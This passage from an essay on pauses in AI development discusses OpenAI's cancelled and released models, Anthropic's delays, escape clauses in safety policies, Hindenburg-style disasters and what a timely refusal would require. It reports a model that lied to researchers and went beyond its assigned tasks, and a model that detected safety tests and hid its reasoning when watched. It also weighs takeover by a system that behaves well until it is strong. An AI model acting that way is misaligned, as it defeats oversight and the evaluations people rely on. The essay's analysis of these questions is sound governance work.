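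OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra came closest to a refusal, because the company had planned to release the model in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said, more mildly, that the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Customers don't want an agent like that either, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. If a company gave up a model that customers liked and only outsiders had reason to fear, that would be stronger evidence of restraint.

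Anthropic's delay is better evidence in that no accident forced it. At the end of November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work such as alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

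*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial". It is substantial by the industry's standards, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but it is short for safety research. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models.

Amodei hopes that good practice will spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in them. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sets this example while building ever more powerful systems, which pushes its rivals to build them too. He thinks Anthropic could set the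 example from second place, and that it makes such sacrifices only some of the time.

### What the companies would not promise

The companies have been less willing to commit themselves in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did choose to delay a model nine months later, so the AI policy publication Transformer was premature in headlining its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. But a company can just as easily abandon a voluntary delay.

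OpenAI's safety rules contain a similar escape clause. Since 2025, they have allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (Rodriguez 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the decision publicly. Even so, the clause allows the least careful company to lower the standard for the others.

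Rodriguez also says that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though testers had told the company they could not tell whether the model was safe. The model detected that it was being tested in about half the safety tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. OpenAI did restrict who could use the model's hacking abilities, but a rule requiring proof of safety would have blocked the release.

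Everybody else has little power to refuse. Rodriguez reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but cancelling a ChatGPT subscription does not protect anyone from an AI that escapes control. Only a government can refuse on the public's behalf. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, although executives at the leading companies were urging caution. Amodei has since asked Congress for rules.

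A slowdown might harm the public less than these disputes suggest. People could keep using today's models if companies stopped building more powerful ones, and The National argues that most businesses have hardly begun to exploit the AI they already have. Builders who gave up asbestos, by contrast, had to find another material for every use. A halt in AI development would mainly hurt the companies, their investors, and the patients and others whom a better model might have helped.

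The shortness of the pauses doesn't by itself show whether the companies were reckless. Engineers may have needed only a few weeks to repair the flaws they had found, or the companies might have waited longer if rivals had not been close behind. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which the danger clearly remained and the company had to choose between safety and its lead.

### A disaster like the Hindenburg's

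In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, warned in The Guardian that the rush to release AI risked a disaster like the Hindenburg's, which could destroy confidence in the technology. The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Thirty-six people died, cinema audiences around the world saw footage of the fire, and passenger airship travel never recovered.

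A sudden public failure may lead people to refuse a technology when slow harm would not. The Hindenburg burned in less than a minute in 1937, and the deaths were clearly linked to the airship. Asbestos was also killing people that year, but they died one at a time, years after exposure, and world use kept growing for another four decades.

Earlier airship disasters had killed more people than the Hindenburg, though. Britain's R101 killed 48 in 1930, and the US Navy's Akron killed 73 in 1933. Britain gave up airships after the R101 crash, but Germany carried on. The Hindenburg fire ended airship travel in 1937, when aeroplanes were about to become a practical replacement. Within about two years, airlines were flying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane.

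Other sudden failures have led people to repair a technology and keep it. Passengers kept flying after the Comet crashes. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators introduced new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, and automated trading continued. Nuclear accidents, however, provoked a powerful backlash in many countries, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the harm such accidents do to people nearby. That backlash may have caused deaths where coal replaced nuclear power, so a shock does not always lead people to refuse the more dangerous technology.

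AI is also a much broader technology than the airship. If a faulty update made self-driving cars kill hundreds of people in one afternoon, governments might ban the cars while companies continued to train the general systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. Customers who blamed one company could switch to another. The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, public and traceable to a single company, and led to a two-week pause in part of that company's training. A deadly accident would probably have a larger effect, but nobody knows how much larger.

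How people respond to smaller disasters may matter more than how many occur. Suppose a visible but survivable AI disaster is ten times as likely in any year as one that ends civilisation. If each visible disaster has a 50% chance of making people stop, they will stop in time in about five out of six cases. If the chance is 10%, they will stop in time in only half of cases. If a system behaves well until it is strong enough to take over, there may be no visible disaster first.

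### What refusal in time would require

A refusal comes in time only if people recognise the danger, agree to stop and carry out the decision while they can still withdraw the system. Governments took 13 years from the first warning about CFCs to adopt the Montreal Protocol, and rich countries needed another nine to end most production. OpenAI stopped its own training almost at once in September 2026, but its decision did not bind anyone else. If an AI went from plainly dangerous to uncontrollable within a year, a treaty negotiated as slowly as the Montreal Protocol would come too late, and a pause by one company would not be enough.

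Governments would therefore have to prepare most of an agreement before they knew whether they needed it. Each side would want proof that the other had stopped. Such proof is feasible while the most powerful models need enormous data centres, because these are hard to hide and inspectors could visit them. It would become much harder to get if small groups could build such models on ordinary computers, or if a company had already published a dangerous model for anyone to copy.

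Someone would also need the power to overrule the most optimistic developer. At present each company mostly decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and the companies have disagreed about this for years. An outside body could set the threshold in advance, for example by forbidding further training once a model passes a set test of dangerous ability. The test would have to work even on models that detect they are being tested.

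The hardest requirement is to maintain a pause for long enough. OpenAI ended its September pause once its engineers had repaired the flaws they found. If a system behaved well only because it had detected the test, testing would not show engineers what to repair. The company would then have to keep a profitable model off the market for months or years because it could not tell whether the model was safe, even if competitors kept releasing theirs.
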